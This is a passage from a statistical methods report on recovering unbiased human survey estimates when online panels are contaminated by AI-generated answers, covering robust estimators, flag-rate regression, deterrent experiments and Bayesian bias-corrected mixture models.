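Assumptions about the contamination can remove the limit and let estimates converge on the truth again, an approach that *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (2025) describes as natural. In the mean-shift model, contaminated observations differ from clean ones only in the mean of their distribution. This suits panel estimates, because a contaminated panel of 500 people still has roughly normal sampling error around a shifted value. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust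 Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (2026) examines which other distributions allow convergence, since earlier work had concentrated on the normal and Laplace distributions.

*Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (Kotekal and Gao, 2024) shows that for normal data this structure is enough even if the shifts are arbitrary, provided the number of shifted observations falls short of half by much more than √*n*. With 100 panels, √*n* is 10, so 45 shifted panels, only 5 short of half, would be too many to rely on this result. Without information about the direction of the shifts, the method can't distinguish a clean group from a shifted one.

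*Estimating minimum effect with outlier selection* (Carpentier, Delattre and colleagues, 2018) adds the assumption that contamination acts in only one direction. In its motivating example, pollution sensors around a city each record the background level plus noise, and local sources can raise a reading but never lower it. The background is therefore the lowest of the sensors' true means. It remains identifiable even if all sensors but one are contaminated, whereas under Huber's model it stops being identifiable once half of them are. If contamination can only raise acceptance rates, the human rate *h* corresponds to the background level and each panel to a sensor.

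Their estimator relies on the low end of the data, which upward contamination disturbs least. The analyst sorts the *n* observations, takes the *q*th smallest, *Y*₍q₎, and adds back the amount by which that value would normally fall below the mean in a clean sample:

estimate = *Y*₍q₎ + σ*z*(*q*/*n*)

Here σ is the standard deviation of a clean observation, and *z*(*q*/*n*) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability *q*/*n*. The correction makes the estimate roughly right on average when there is no contamination. Contamination makes the *q*th smallest value somewhat too high, because the sample then has fewer clean observations that could supply the low values.

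Suppose there are 100 panels, each with a standard error of 2.2 points, and contamination has pushed 40 of them far upward. The median of all 100 falls at the 83rd percentile of the clean panels, about 2.1 points too high. The fifth smallest value, after correction, is only about 0.6 points too high. If 60 panels are contaminated, the median comes from a contaminated panel, while the corrected fifth smallest value is about 1.1 points too high. A smaller *q* reduces the bias further but makes the estimate noisier. Carpentier and colleagues therefore use the median when contamination is rare and move toward the minimum as it becomes more common.

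Adding panels reduces the remaining bias very slowly. If the contaminated fraction stays fixed and contaminated values can follow any distribution shifted upward, the smallest achievable error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log *n*), where *n* is the number of panels. Halving the error from 100 panels would take about 100 million panels. If contaminated panels are normal with a shifted mean, the rate improves to 1/(log *n*)^(3/2) and about 1,500 panels would be enough, but this requires a more complicated estimator. No evaluator has even 1,500 panels.

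With six panels, the benefit comes simply from using the direction in which panels lean. Since *z*(1/6) is 0.97, the correction to the lowest panel is 0.97 × 2.2 = 2.1 points. Over repeated samples from the six-panel example, the lowest estimate would average just under 40%, because sampling noise sometimes pushes panel 1, 2 or 3 below its expected value. The corrected minimum would average 42.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. This is much better than the median's 48%, and it uses no flag rates.

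Such an estimate is fragile, however, because it depends on the clean panels differing only by sampling error. If unaided people's acceptance rates varied between platforms with a τ of 5 points, the lowest of six clean panels would average about 33%. The corrected minimum would then be about 35%, five points below the human average. Carpentier and colleagues can estimate an unknown σ from the distance between two low quantiles, but six panels provide too few low values for this.

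The corrected minimum also assumes that no panel's rate is biased downward. If a tenth of one otherwise clean panel consisted of careless people who answer no to everything, its rate would be 36%, and the corrected minimum would fall to about 38%. A single panel that errs in the wrong direction can therefore spoil the estimate, a weakness the median was designed to avoid. For items that the model accepts less often than people do, the analyst has to use the highest panels instead of the lowest. The corrected minimum is best treated as a check on the other estimates. If it is far below the median, as it is here, either the panels lean upward or people really do differ between platforms.

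### Why guarantees for untrusted sources lapse

Computer scientists have studied a problem that looks even closer to pooling panels. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, consider many sources that each supply a batch of *k* answers. A fraction ε of the sources is bad and can submit anything, even answers chosen after seeing everybody else's. The remaining sources are good, meaning that their answers come from distributions within a distance η of the true one. With enough sources, the true distribution can be estimated with an error of order

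η + ε/√*k*

They also prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even with infinitely many sources.

When the good sources are exactly right (η = 0), this is much smaller than the error of order ε that remains when an evaluator ignores which source each answer came from. A bad source can submit a batch far from the truth, which makes it conspicuous, or stay within normal sampling error, about 1/√*k*, where it does little harm. If one source in six is bad and each source supplies 500 answers, the unavoidable error is on the order of 0.4 points. If a sixth of all answers were bad and spread over every source, it could be on the order of 17 points.

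Qiao and Valiant's proof that the error is attainable covers only cases where fewer than one source in 900 is bad, and their algorithm is slow when there are many possible answers. Jain and Orlitsky (2019), in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, give a fast algorithm that works when any fraction below half is bad, with an error only slightly larger. It compares each source with the median source and deletes sources at random, with the most deviant most likely to be deleted, until the total deviation is small. In their simulations with up to 49% bad sources, it did nearly as well as a method given a list of the bad sources.

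Neither result is very informative about six panels. Jain and Orlitsky's proof assumes many sources and contains a constant of 100. With one bad source in six and 500 answers from each, their formula would limit the error in an acceptance rate to about 50 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful in practice. Their simulations suggest that the method performs far better than this limit, but with six panels it can do little more than trimming.

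The larger problem is that η must cover the error of every panel counted as good, and no way of dividing the six panels gives a useful guarantee. If an evaluator counts only panels 5 and 6 as bad, η must be at least 12 points, which is panel 4's error. The guarantee then allows an error of at least that order, while the plain average is already within 9.8 points of the truth. Counting panel 4 as bad too would reduce η to panel 3's error of 4 points, but half of the panels would then be bad, and the guarantee requires fewer than half.

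On contaminated platforms, most panels usually lean toward the model. The theory fits a data set in which a few sources are corrupt and the rest are honest, such as a network with some broken sensors. When LLM answers reach nearly every panel, each source is slightly wrong in the same direction. That error enters through η, and larger batches do not reduce it. For cases where at least half of the sources are bad, Qiao and Valiant mention giving a short list of candidate answers instead of one, or adding a small amount of trusted data.

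### Testing for a shared direction

Before relying on a median or a heavy-tailed model, an evaluator should check whether the panels lean the same way. The quickest check is to correlate the panels' acceptance rates with their flag rates. In the six-panel example, flag rates rise from 4.3% to 43.2% in the same order as acceptance rates. Allowing for sampling noise, the correlation would be about 0.96. If contamination were unrelated to the answers, the chance that both rates would rank six panels in the same order would be 1 in 720. With four panels it would be 1 in 24, so an evaluator with fewer than four can't learn much from this test.

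In the data of Kennedy and colleagues, the six sources' shares of bogus respondents correlate at about 0.92 with their "right direction" figures, but this doesn't prove that contamination caused the differences. If bogus respondents made up 6% of a sample and all of them gave the positive answer, they would raise a figure of 30% by only about four points, and the gap between the two kinds of source was six to nine points. Sources that attract more bogus respondents also recruit their genuine ones differently.

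Comparing flagged and unflagged respondents within each panel avoids most of that confounding. In panel 4, the test with 70% sensitivity and 3% false positives would flag a group that accepts the action 76% of the time, while the unflagged respondents accept it 45% of the time. If the difference has the same sign in every panel, the errors share a direction. The flags must not depend on the answers themselves. Kennedy and colleagues counted people who approved of everything as bogus, which by itself raises approval among bogus respondents, so they excluded these people and looked at the other bogus respondents. Of those who had taken the survey more than once, 80% approved of the 2010 health care law, as did 71% of those who had given several irrelevant text answers. Public support was 50% in a separate poll at about that time.

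An evaluation with many items allows a second check, which doesn't require flagging individual respondents. The evaluator uses the panel with the lowest flag rate as a reference and counts the items on which another panel differs from it in the model's direction. If the differences have no shared direction, this should happen on about half the items. Suppose the other panel's contaminated share is 10 percentage points higher and the model differs from people by 20 points on each item. The expected difference between the panels is 2 points, with a standard error of about 3 points, which is too small to detect on any single item. But about 30 of 40 items would differ in the model's direction, and even 26 would be unusual by chance if the items were independent.

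The items are not fully independent, since the same people answer all of them. The evaluator should therefore resample respondents, keeping each person's answers together, to estimate the uncertainty in the number of items on which a panel leans toward the model. Sampling error in the reference panel also affects both the other panels' measured deviations from it and the side on which the model appears to lie. On items where people and the model are close, this alone makes other panels seem to lean toward the model. The evaluator can solve this by splitting the reference panel at random, using one half to determine on which side the model lies and the other to measure the deviations.

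The test still can't distinguish a contaminated platform from one whose users really think more like the model, perhaps because they are younger or use chatbots more. Surveys that the same platform ran before ChatGPT can help, because a lean already present then can't come from LLM answers.

The evaluator must also specify the expected direction for each item in advance. Mercer found that respondents who said yes to nearly everything favoured Donald Trump over Kamala Harris by 30 points when asked about their 2024 vote. In three earlier opt-in samples, such respondents claimed to have voted for Joe Biden over Trump in 2020, by 34 to 51 points. These errors seem to cancel out when sorted by party, but in all four samples they favour the candidate who won the election.

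Another bias can also offset the effect of contamination, making it harder to detect. Before screening, Mercer's 2024 sample had the candidates tied at 48% each, close to the actual result. Removing respondents who failed trap questions put Harris three points ahead, and an automated prescreening service put her six points ahead. Harris supporters were apparently overrepresented among the genuine respondents, and the bogus respondents had offset this. A panel that agrees with other panels, or even with a known benchmark, may therefore still be contaminated.

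Both the correlation with flag rates and the count across items depend on panels being contaminated to different degrees. If all six panels came from one platform and each had the average contaminated share of 24.5%, they would all show about 49.8%. The flag rates would match, τ would be close to zero, and the random-effects interval would run from about 48% to 52%. To detect a shared lean, an evaluator should therefore recruit panels in different ways and include at least one that is likely to be nearly clean.

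## Regressing panel estimates on their contaminated share

If acceptance rates rise with flag rates across panels, an evaluator can use that pattern to remove the shared bias as well as detect it. The evaluator fits a line to the panels' acceptance rates as a function of their flag rates, then reads off the acceptance rate at the point where contamination would be zero.

### The line and its intercept

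The contamination equation is already a straight line in ε. Adding two sources of scatter gives a regression model for panel *j*:

*y*ⱼ = *h* + (*m* − *h*)εⱼ + *u*ⱼ + *e*ⱼ

Here *e*ⱼ is sampling error, and *u*ⱼ is the panel effect, with standard deviation τ, which measures how far unaided people in panel *j* differ from the average across panels. The intercept estimates *h*, the answer of unaided people, and the slope estimates how far contaminated answers differ from *h*.

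In the six-panel example, acceptance rises by four points for every ten points of contamination, so the slope is 0.40. With an intercept of 40%, this implies a contaminated mean *m* of 80%. All three figures are correct, although the lowest panel estimate is 40.8%. The intercept can be lower than every panel estimate because the regression, unlike an ordinary weighted average, gives the most contaminated panel a negative weight.

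| Panel | Contaminated share (ε) | Expected flag rate | Share accepting (*y*) | Weight in the intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4.3% | 40.8% | 37.6% |
| 2 | 5% | 6.4% | 42.0% | 34.8% |
| 3 | 10% | 9.7% | 44.0% | 30.2% |
| 4 | 30% | 23.1% | 52.0% | 11.5% |
| 5 | 40% | 29.8% | 56.0% | 2.2% |
| 6 | 60% | 43.2% | 64.0% | −16.4% |

With *J* panels that have about the same sampling error *s*, the intercept's standard error is

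√(*s*² + τ²) × √(1/*J* + ε̄² / Σ(εⱼ − ε̄)²)

where ε̄ is the average contaminated share. For the six panels the second factor is 0.63, so the standard error is 1.4 points if unaided people are the same everywhere and 2.3 points if τ is 3 points. The evaluator also has to estimate τ from only four degrees of freedom, because six panels have to determine both an intercept and a slope. A typical 95% interval would then run from about 33.5% to 46.5%. It is wide, but it is centred on the right value. Adding six more panels with the same mix would narrow it to about 36% to 44%, whereas more panels only made the random-effects interval close in on 49.8%.

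Omitting Panel 6 raises the standard error only from 1.4 to 1.5 points, so an evaluator who distrusts MTurk can leave it out and lose little precision. Either way, the evaluator should report the intercept with each panel omitted in turn.

### Why zero flags is the wrong place to stop

Regressing acceptance on uncorrected flag rates gives an intercept that is too low to be the mean for a panel with no contamination. In the example, the test has a sensitivity of 70% and a false-positive rate of 3%, and the fitted line has a slope of 0.597 and an intercept of 38.2%. A panel with no contamination would still have a flag rate of 3%, where the line's height is 40.0%. A fully contaminated panel would have a flag rate of 70%, where the line's height is the contaminated mean of 80%.

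An evaluator can therefore estimate *h* without knowing the test's sensitivity, which is usually the quantity they know least about. If the test caught only 40% of contaminated responses in every panel, the flag rates would run from 3.7% to 25.2% and the line would be steeper, but its height at a flag rate of 3% would still be 40.0%. Sensitivity matters only if it differs between panels. If it were 40% in the three least contaminated panels and 70% in the others, the estimate of *h* would rise to 41.0%.

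An error in the false-positive rate does carry over into the estimate. If the true rate is 5% and the evaluator reads the line at 3%, the estimate is 38.8%. For a line through the seven platforms in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, the evaluator should read it at 2.4%, the false-positive rate measured in person. This would overcorrect if genuine people fail more often online.

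### What genetics and publication bias teach

Geneticists have used a closely related regression for a decade. Mendelian randomisation estimates how an exposure such as blood pressure affects a disease by comparing people with different genetic variants. Dividing a variant's association with the disease by its association with blood pressure gives an estimate of the effect of blood pressure. This estimate is biased if the variant also affects the disease by another route, and averaging over many variants doesn't remove the bias if most of these other effects are in the same direction.

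Bowden, Davey Smith and Burgess proposed MR-Egger regression for this problem in *Mendelian randomization with invalid instruments* (2015). It regresses the variants' associations with the disease on their associations with the exposure and leaves the intercept free. The intercept estimates the average side effect, and the slope estimates the causal effect even if every variant is biased. This works only if the size of a variant's side effect is independent of how strongly the variant affects the exposure.

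For panels, the roles of the slope and intercept are reversed, so the slope contains the bias and the intercept is the target. The independence condition now concerns recruitment. How unaided people on a platform would answer must be unrelated to how contaminated that platform is (*u*ⱼ must be independent of εⱼ).

Bowden and colleagues simulated 25 variants with side effects in one direction and no true causal effect. In their largest samples, the ordinary weighted average wrongly detected an effect in 79% of the data sets, while MR-Egger did so in about 5%. But MR-Egger needs many variants. With only three, its standard error was almost four times that of the weighted average. On real data for 29 variants, MR-Egger shrank the estimated effect of systolic blood pressure on heart disease from 0.054 to 0.015 (in log-odds per unit of pressure), and the result was no longer statistically significant.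 Blood pressure almost certainly affects heart disease, so this kind of correction can also hide a real effect.

Burgess and Thompson (2017), in *Interpreting findings from Mendelian randomization using the MR-Egger method*, add that a single variant can reverse the sign of the estimate, and that MR-Egger can be more biased than the plain average if the side effects all act through the same confounder. Panels face a similar risk because how a platform recruits people affects both its contamination and its members' opinions.

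Meta-analysts extrapolate in a similar way to correct for publication bias. Small studies tend to be published only if they find large effects, so published effects grow with the standard error. In *Meta-Regression Approximations to Reduce Publication Selection Bias*, Stanley and Doucouliagos regress the effect on its standard error or variance and use the intercept to predict the result of a perfectly precise study. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objects that this correction adds substantial bias where none existed.

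The same can happen with panels. Suppose contaminated answers match those of each panel's genuine members, so contamination doesn't bias the estimates, but unaided acceptance happens to be two points higher for every ten points of contamination. If unaided people average 40% across the six panels, the plain average is correct, but the regression lowers it to 35.1%.

### Errors in the contaminated shares

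Random errors in the estimated ε spread the panels out horizontally and so flatten the line. If *m* is above *h*, a flatter line has an intercept that is too high, and some of the contamination stays in the baseline. Bowden, Del Greco M and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the suitability of summary data for two-sample Mendelian randomization analyses*, show that the expected slope is roughly the true slope multiplied by

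variance of the true values / (variance of the true values + average error variance)

They estimate this ratio with an *I*² statistic, (*Q* − *J* + 1)/*Q*, where *Q* is Cochran's statistic for the predictor, the estimated ε. They advise caution if it is below 0.9. In the six-panel example it is about 0.99, because sampling errors of two or three points are small compared with the range of ε, from 2% to 60%.

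The regression is barely worth doing when panels have similar contaminated shares, as they may on good platforms. Sehgal and colleagues found AI assistance in so few Prolific submissions that several Prolific panels might hardly differ in ε. Suppose six panels of 500 have contaminated shares of 3%, 4%, 5%, 6%, 8% and 10%, and separate groups of 500 supply the flag rates. The ratio is then about 0.7, so the slope falls from 0.40 to 0.28, and the intercept is 40.7%. The intercept's standard error would be 2.4 points even if ε were known exactly, which is as large as the bias in the plain average of 42.4%.

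Dividing the slope by *I*² would seem to undo the flattening, but Bowden and colleagues found this unstable, because an estimated *I*² can land near zero by chance. They prefer simulation–extrapolation (SIMEX), which makes the errors worse on purpose to learn what they do:

1. Add random noise to each estimated ε, so that its error variance becomes 1 + λ times as large, and refit the line. Repeat this many times and average the slopes.
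2. Do the same for several values of λ, such as 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.
3. Fit a curve to the average slopes and extend it back to λ = −1, where the error variance would be zero.

For the six good panels, the average slope would be about 0.28 with no added noise, 0.22 at λ = 1 and 0.18 at λ = 2. A quadratic curve through these points reaches 0.37 at λ = −1, close to the true 0.40, and the intercept becomes 40.2%. SIMEX reduces bias but adds no information, so the interval stays wide.

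SIMEX in this form assumes that errors in ε are unrelated to errors in *y*, but the same respondents usually supply both. A panel that happens to draw a few extra contaminated responses then has both a higher flag rate and a higher acceptance rate, which offsets part of the flattening. Bowden (2017), in *Misconceptions on the use of MR-Egger regression*, advises against the standard method when both associations come from the same people. An evaluator can split each panel at random and take flags from one half and answers from the other, though the estimates will be less precise.

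### When contaminated platforms attract different people

Confounding is harder to fix, because more data does not reduce it. Contaminated platforms may have less attentive members as well as more AI answers. If the tests miss careless people but their share rises in proportion to ε, the intercept is still correct, because their share is also zero when ε is zero, but the implied *m* is wrong. If every panel instead contains the same 5% of random clickers whom no test flags, they bias the intercept, raising it by half a percentage point on a yes/no question to which 40% of people would say yes.

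Differences between genuine respondents on different panels are a bigger problem for this regression. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, the MTurk respondents were younger than those on Prolific and more willing to give others technology advice, and both differences could plausibly affect their views of AI. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) found substantial differences between a Prolific sample and a nationally representative one, even though the Prolific sample closely matched the census on age and sex.

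Suppose again that unaided acceptance rises by two points for every ten points of contamination, from 35.5% in panel 1 to 47.1% in panel 6, with an average of 40%. This time, 80% of contaminated answers accept the action. The regression gives 35.9%, which is about four points too low but closer than the plain average of 48.9%. Yet no panel lies more than one point from the line, so a good fit doesn't rule out confounding. The residuals can't be used to detect it either, because least squares makes them uncorrelated with ε whether or not there is confounding. Geneticists have looked for a test of their independence condition, but Bowden rejects proposed tests as flawed, as do Burgess and Thompson.

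The contaminated mean, *m*, may also differ between platforms. If it varies at random, the intercept is right on average, but the most contaminated panels scatter more around the line. If it varies systematically, the relationship is no longer a straight line and the intercept can be biased. For example, if *m* is 80% in panels 1 to 3 and 60% in panels 4 to 6, perhaps because careless clicking is more common there, the intercept is 41.1%. With the two values swapped, it is 38.9%. Both errors are small compared with the 9.8-point error in the plain average.

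### Randomising a deterrent within each panel

All these comparisons rely on platforms that differ in many ways. An evaluator can instead create differences in ε by randomly assigning each panel's members to take the survey with or without a deterrent. The two arms then contain the same kinds of people and differ only in the deterrent.

Economists use the same idea for untrustworthy predictors. In *Spurious precision in meta-analysis of observational research*, Irsova, Bom and colleagues (2025) use sample size to predict precision because researchers' choices may distort the standard errors they report. Here the random assignment predicts ε. In *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026) recommend recruiting broadly for a first study and inviting only the high-quality participants to the main one. Screening respondents this way should yield cleaner data,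 but it can't replace random assignment, because comparing those participants with the rest would again mean comparing different people.

Let ε₀ and *y*₀ be the contaminated share and acceptance rate without the deterrent, and ε₁ and *y*₁ the same quantities with it. If the deterrent leaves *h* and *m* unchanged, then

*m* − *h* = (*y*₀ − *y*₁) / (ε₀ − ε₁)

*h* = (*y*₁ − *r* *y*₀) / (1 − *r*), where *r* = ε₁/ε₀

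If *f*₀ and *f*₁ are the two flag rates and *F* is the false-positive rate, then *r* = (*f*₁ − *F*)/(*f*₀ − *F*). The sensitivity cancels here too, as long as it is the same in both arms.

Suppose a deterrent halves contamination in panel 4, from 30% to 15%, and acceptance falls from 52% to 46%. Then *h* = (0.46 − 0.5 × 0.52)/0.5 = 40%. With 250 people in each arm, this estimate has a standard error of 7 points, too large to be useful alone. The evaluator can combine panels by giving each its own intercept, fitting one slope to the differences between arms, and averaging the intercepts. If the deterrent halves ε in all six panels and τ is 3 points, the standard error is 2.6 points, slightly more than the 2.3 points of the ordinary regression. In the confounded example, this design gives 40.3% instead of 35.9%.

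The deterrent has to work, and the evidence that it does is mixed. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, the strongest combinations of measures cut LLM use by a little over 40%. On Prolific, *A Penny for Your Prompts* found suspected use among 8% of the 50 people who were not asked to avoid AI and none of the 50 who were, but the samples were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. The same request also deterred some AI agents. Claude's browser agent completed the ordinary survey in 17 of 30 attempts and the version with the request in none. Perplexity's agent went from 21 of 30 to 7, and Gemini's refused every version. These tests date from February 2026, and current agents may behave differently.

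On a good panel, halving ε from 6% to 3% would change acceptance by only 1.2 points, which is too small to detect with arms of 250 people. The design is most useful on marketplaces and MTurk.

### When the deterrent itself changes the answers

Any direct effect of the deterrent on genuine people enters the estimate multiplied by about 1/(1 − *r*), so a weak deterrent magnifies this bias as well as noise. If a request not to use AI made unaided people two points less accepting of an AI-related action, panel 4's second arm would show 44.3% instead of 46%, and the estimate of *h* would be 36.6%. If the deterrent removed only a quarter of the contamination, the same effect would lower the estimate to 33.8%.

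Such effects are plausible, since a warning about AI could easily cause the spillover that Rilla and colleagues describe, in which people behave differently because they expect AI in a study. In the summarisation experiment, a direct request not to use LLMs lowered the share of essential keywords by 6.2%, even among summaries that the classifier judged human. The request may have caused part of this drop by reducing undetected LLM summaries, which keep more keywords. But putting the text in an image or blocking copying also reduced LLM use, and neither had a significant effect on the keywords, so the request may well have changed how people wrote.

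A deterrent can also change the contamination that remains. When pasting was impossible on MTurk, many respondents gave poor answers. If half of panel 4's chatbot users switched to random clicking on a yes/no question, and the test flagged only chatbot answers, *h* would be 43%. Blocking pasting also disables paste logging. If sensitivity fell from 70% to 50% in the arm with pasting blocked, the deterrent would look more effective than it was, and *h* would be 42.8%. Flag rates for this design should therefore come from checks that the deterrent doesn't affect, such as a perceptual test.

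Giving both versions to verified people would measure the direct effect on genuine answers. Reliably detecting a two-percentage-point effect on a single yes/no item takes about 10,000 people per arm. If the effect is averaged over 40 loosely related items, several hundred per arm may be enough, though an effect confined to a few items could go unnoticed.

An easier check is to randomise two unlike deterrents, such as a request and an image of the question text, and estimate *h* from each. If the estimates differ by more than sampling error, at least one deterrent has changed something besides the amount of contamination. For questions about AI itself, an image is the safer choice because it doesn't mention AI, but it does little against agents that read the screen. The evaluator should also compare how many people finish each version. Losing agents that refuse the request is harmless, but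 genuine people may also drop out if they find the request insulting or the image hard to read.

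## Mixture models that give biased panels a direction

The regression is imprecise when panels have similar contaminated shares, but an evaluator usually has some idea which way contaminated answers lean. A mixture model can use this information if it lets biased panels have a different mean. The mixtures described earlier only gave outlying panels a wider spread around the same mean.

### Verde's model

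Higgins and colleagues divide the variation between studies into diversity, meaning real differences in populations or treatments, and bias from poor design or conduct. They argue that the pooled result should describe only the true effects. The statistician Pablo Verde published a model in 2021 that separates the two. Applied to panels, it has four steps:

1. Unaided people on panel *j*'s platform have an acceptance rate θⱼ. These rates follow a normal distribution with mean *h* and standard deviation τ.
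2. A switch, *I*ⱼ, is 1 if the panel is biased and 0 if it is not. Each panel is biased with probability π.
3. Bias shifts the panel's rate by βⱼ, so the panel measures θⱼ + *I*ⱼβⱼ.
4. The observed share *y*ⱼ equals that value plus sampling error.

*A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* gives the distribution that results from the first three steps. In the notation used here, it is

θⱼ + *I*ⱼβⱼ ~ (1 − π) *N*(*h*, τ²) + π *N*(*h* + *B*, τ²/*q*ⱼ)

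where *B* is the average shift of the biased panels and *q*ⱼ, a number between 0 and 1, widens their spread. Setting *B* to zero gives a mixture that only inflates the variance. With *B* free, a group of high panels can count as evidence of a large shift instead of pulling *h* upward. As the review notes, *B* can be estimated only if the shifts of all biased panels come from a distribution with a common mean.

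Verde's software assumes that bias raises results. The code of the R function *Bias-Corrected Meta-Analysis for Combining Studies of Different Types and Quality* sorts the results, labels the lowest as unbiased and the highest as biased, and by default gives *B* a uniform prior from 0 to 10. An evaluator whose model accepts an action less often than people do would have to reverse the scale first. The default range also needs changing, because it is too narrow for heavy contamination if results are in percentage points and allows implausibly large shifts if they are in log-odds.

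### Clusters of panels with similar bias

A single bell curve may describe the shifts badly, for example if two MTurk panels share a large shift while three marketplace panels share a small one. *A Bias-Corrected Bayesian Nonparametric Model for Combining Studies With Varying Quality* (Verde and Rosner, 2025) therefore uses a Dirichlet-process prior, which lets the data shape the distribution of βⱼ.

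This prior works like repeatedly breaking pieces off a stick of length 1. Each break takes, on average, a fraction 1/(1 + α) of what is left. Each piece represents a cluster, and its length is the probability that a biased study belongs to that cluster. All studies in a cluster have the same shift, drawn from a normal distribution. A larger α spreads the probability over more, smaller clusters.

Verde and Rosner simulated meta-analyses of 20 and 30 studies, in which none, 10%, 30% or 50% were biased upward. The usual random-effects estimate was already too high with two biased studies out of 20. Both bias-corrected models gave estimates close to the truth even when half the studies were biased, and correct estimates when none were. Verde and Rosner call the experiment neither extensive nor fully conclusive. It also favoured the models by using large shifts, the smallest of which was more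 than 2.7 times the standard deviation of the unbiased results. In the six-panel example, by contrast, contamination shifts panels 1 to 3 by less than two standard errors.

Verde and Rosner's COVID-19 example shows how much the priors can matter. Eighteen observational studies had compared how often patients with and without high blood pressure needed mechanical help with breathing. The random-effects model gave an odds ratio of 2.96 (95% interval 2.33–3.76), and the bias-corrected model gave 1.98 (0.52–3.35). The bias-corrected model used informative priors, based on the assumptions that bias could only raise the odds ratio and that about 15 of the 18 studies were biased. With default priors, which set no direction for the bias and put the expected share of biased studies at about a third, the result was 2.57 (1.60–3.86). The informative priors therefore account for more than half of the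 drop from 2.96 to 1.98.

The priors mattered less in 31 trials of stem-cell treatment for heart disease. The random-effects model estimated that treatment improved the heart's pumping by 2.92 points, while the corrected model estimated 1.51 with default priors and 1.12 with informative ones. The intervals for both corrected estimates included zero. None of the four studies in the most suspect cluster clearly reported how it randomised patients.

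Six panels are too few for this version. Verde and Rosner keep α above 0.5 to avoid numerical problems, and they cap it so that the number of clusters does not exceed the expected number of biased studies. With the default prior on π, the cap for six panels is 0.2, which is below the 0.5 minimum, so an evaluator would need at least 11 panels.

### Why the outcomes cannot identify the clean group

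In the six-panel example, a mixture model with two means could put panels 1 to 3, which average 42.3%, in one group and panels 4 to 6, which average 57.3%, in the other. Either the low group is clean and bias raised the high group by 15 points, or the high group is clean and bias lowered the low group by 15 points. If both groups have the same spread around their means, the two explanations fit the six results equally well.

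The tie breaks if the model allows biased panels to vary more than clean ones. Because the low group is tighter, the best fit with that group clean is then about five times as likely as the best fit with the high group clean. That is correct here, but tightness is an unreliable guide. In the earlier pool, two clean panels showed 39% and 41% and four contaminated ones showed 55% to 57%. Neither group varies more than sampling error would explain, so the outcomes give no reason to prefer either. Verde and Rosner's default prior then favours the wrong explanation, that the four contaminated panels are clean, by about 1.4 to 1, because it gives more weight to biased studies being a minority.

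A prior that allows only upward bias improves the estimate in both cases. In the pool with two clean panels, the estimate becomes 40%, compared with a median of 55.5%. In the six-panel example, it becomes 42.3%, and the error falls from 9.8 points to 2.3. The remaining error comes from the switch, which treats panels 1 to 3 as completely clean. If the evaluator wrongly allows only downward bias, the estimate is 57.3%, much worse than the plain average of 49.8%.

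The outcomes also provide little information about how many panels are biased. *Bayesian workflow for bias-adjustment model in meta-analysis* (Jung and Aloe, 2025) applied an extension of Verde's model to 76 studies of classes taught jointly by two teachers. When Jung and Aloe raised the prior median for the share of biased studies from 55% to 70% in steps of five percentage points, the estimated shares largely followed, at 49%, 59%, 65% and 70%. The ordinary random-effects model scored better on a standard measure of predictive accuracy, but Jung and Aloe argue that correcting for known flaws can justify the more complex model. A measure of fit is likewise unlikely to reveal a shared bias among panels.

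### A version for contaminated panels

The model below adapts Verde's to survey panels. **It is a proposal built from published parts, not a validated method.** For panel *j* and item *k*, the observed share is

*y*ⱼₖ = θⱼₖ + *I*ⱼβⱼₖ + sampling error

where θⱼₖ varies around *h*ₖ, the human mean for that item. The proposal changes two parts of the original model.

The first change lets the probability of bias depend on the panel's flag rate, *f*ⱼ:

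logit *P*(*I*ⱼ = 1) = *a* + *b* *f*ⱼ

In *Synthesizing cross-design evidence and cross-format data using network meta-regression*, Hamza, Chalkou and colleagues (2022) use this kind of equation to predict bias from the characteristics of medical studies. They warn that such models need several studies at different levels of risk. In an example with only six studies, they instead set a prior by hand for each study's probability of bias, with an average of 99% for high-risk studies and 1% for low-risk ones. An evaluator with six panels should also set these priors by hand. The average could be close to 100% for unscreened marketplace panels and close to 0% for a panel with supervised respondents.

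The second change gives the shift both a direction and a size. By the contamination equation, a panel's shift should be about ε(*m* − *h*), so the prior is

βⱼₖ ~ *N*(εⱼ(*m*ₖ − *h*ₖ), ω²), with *m*ₖ ~ *N*(*t*ₖ, σ²)

Here *t*ₖ is the tested model's own answer to the item, σ expresses how far contaminated answers may differ from it, and ω allows for other deviations. The prior for εⱼ comes from the platform's range and the corrected flag rate. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes a precedent for this form by Wheaton and colleagues. Their model combines studies of two populations with studies of mixed samples, and shifts each mixed sample's effect in proportion to the second population's share of the sample.

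The tested model's answer is a good centre for *m*ₖ only if most contaminated answers come from similar chatbots. If two thirds of a panel's contaminated answers to a yes/no question are random clicks and the rest come from a chatbot that answers yes 80% of the time, the prior should be centred on ⅔ × 50% + ⅓ × 80% = 60%. The spread of answers among several popular chatbots gives a rough lower limit for σ.

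Before fitting the model, the evaluator should simulate panels from these priors and check that the results are plausible. When Jung and Aloe did this with the software's default range for *B*, the simulated effects averaged 2.5, although no real study in their data had found an effect above 1.78. If ε is between 3% and 15% for a Prolific panel, and contaminated answers differ from human answers by 40 points, most of the simulated shifts should be between one and six points.

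If every panel may be contaminated, all the switches are effectively 1 and the model becomes the earlier regression with a prior on *m*. In the six-panel example, with a σ of 10 points, a τ of 3 points and shares estimated from flags, the prior lowers the standard error of *h* only from 2.5 points to 2.4. The prior helps much more when the contaminated shares are similar. For the six good panels with shares from 3% to 10%, it lowers the standard error from 2.4 points to 1.1, under the same assumptions as before.

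### Sharing the contaminated share across items

The same respondents usually answer many items, so each item provides some evidence about their panel's ε. If contaminated answers match the tested model's, contamination shrinks the panel's gap to the model by the same factor, 1 − εⱼ, on every item. On an item where contaminated and human answers differ by 20 points, comparing panels 4 and 1 would estimate the difference in their contaminated shares with a standard error of about 16 points. Forty such items would reduce that to 2.5 points if people's answers to different items were independent. Because they aren't independent, the real standard error would be larger, and the analysis should resample whole respondents. Items on which the model and people agree provide almost no evidence about ε. Ten items with a 40-point difference provide about as much as 40 items with a 20-point difference.

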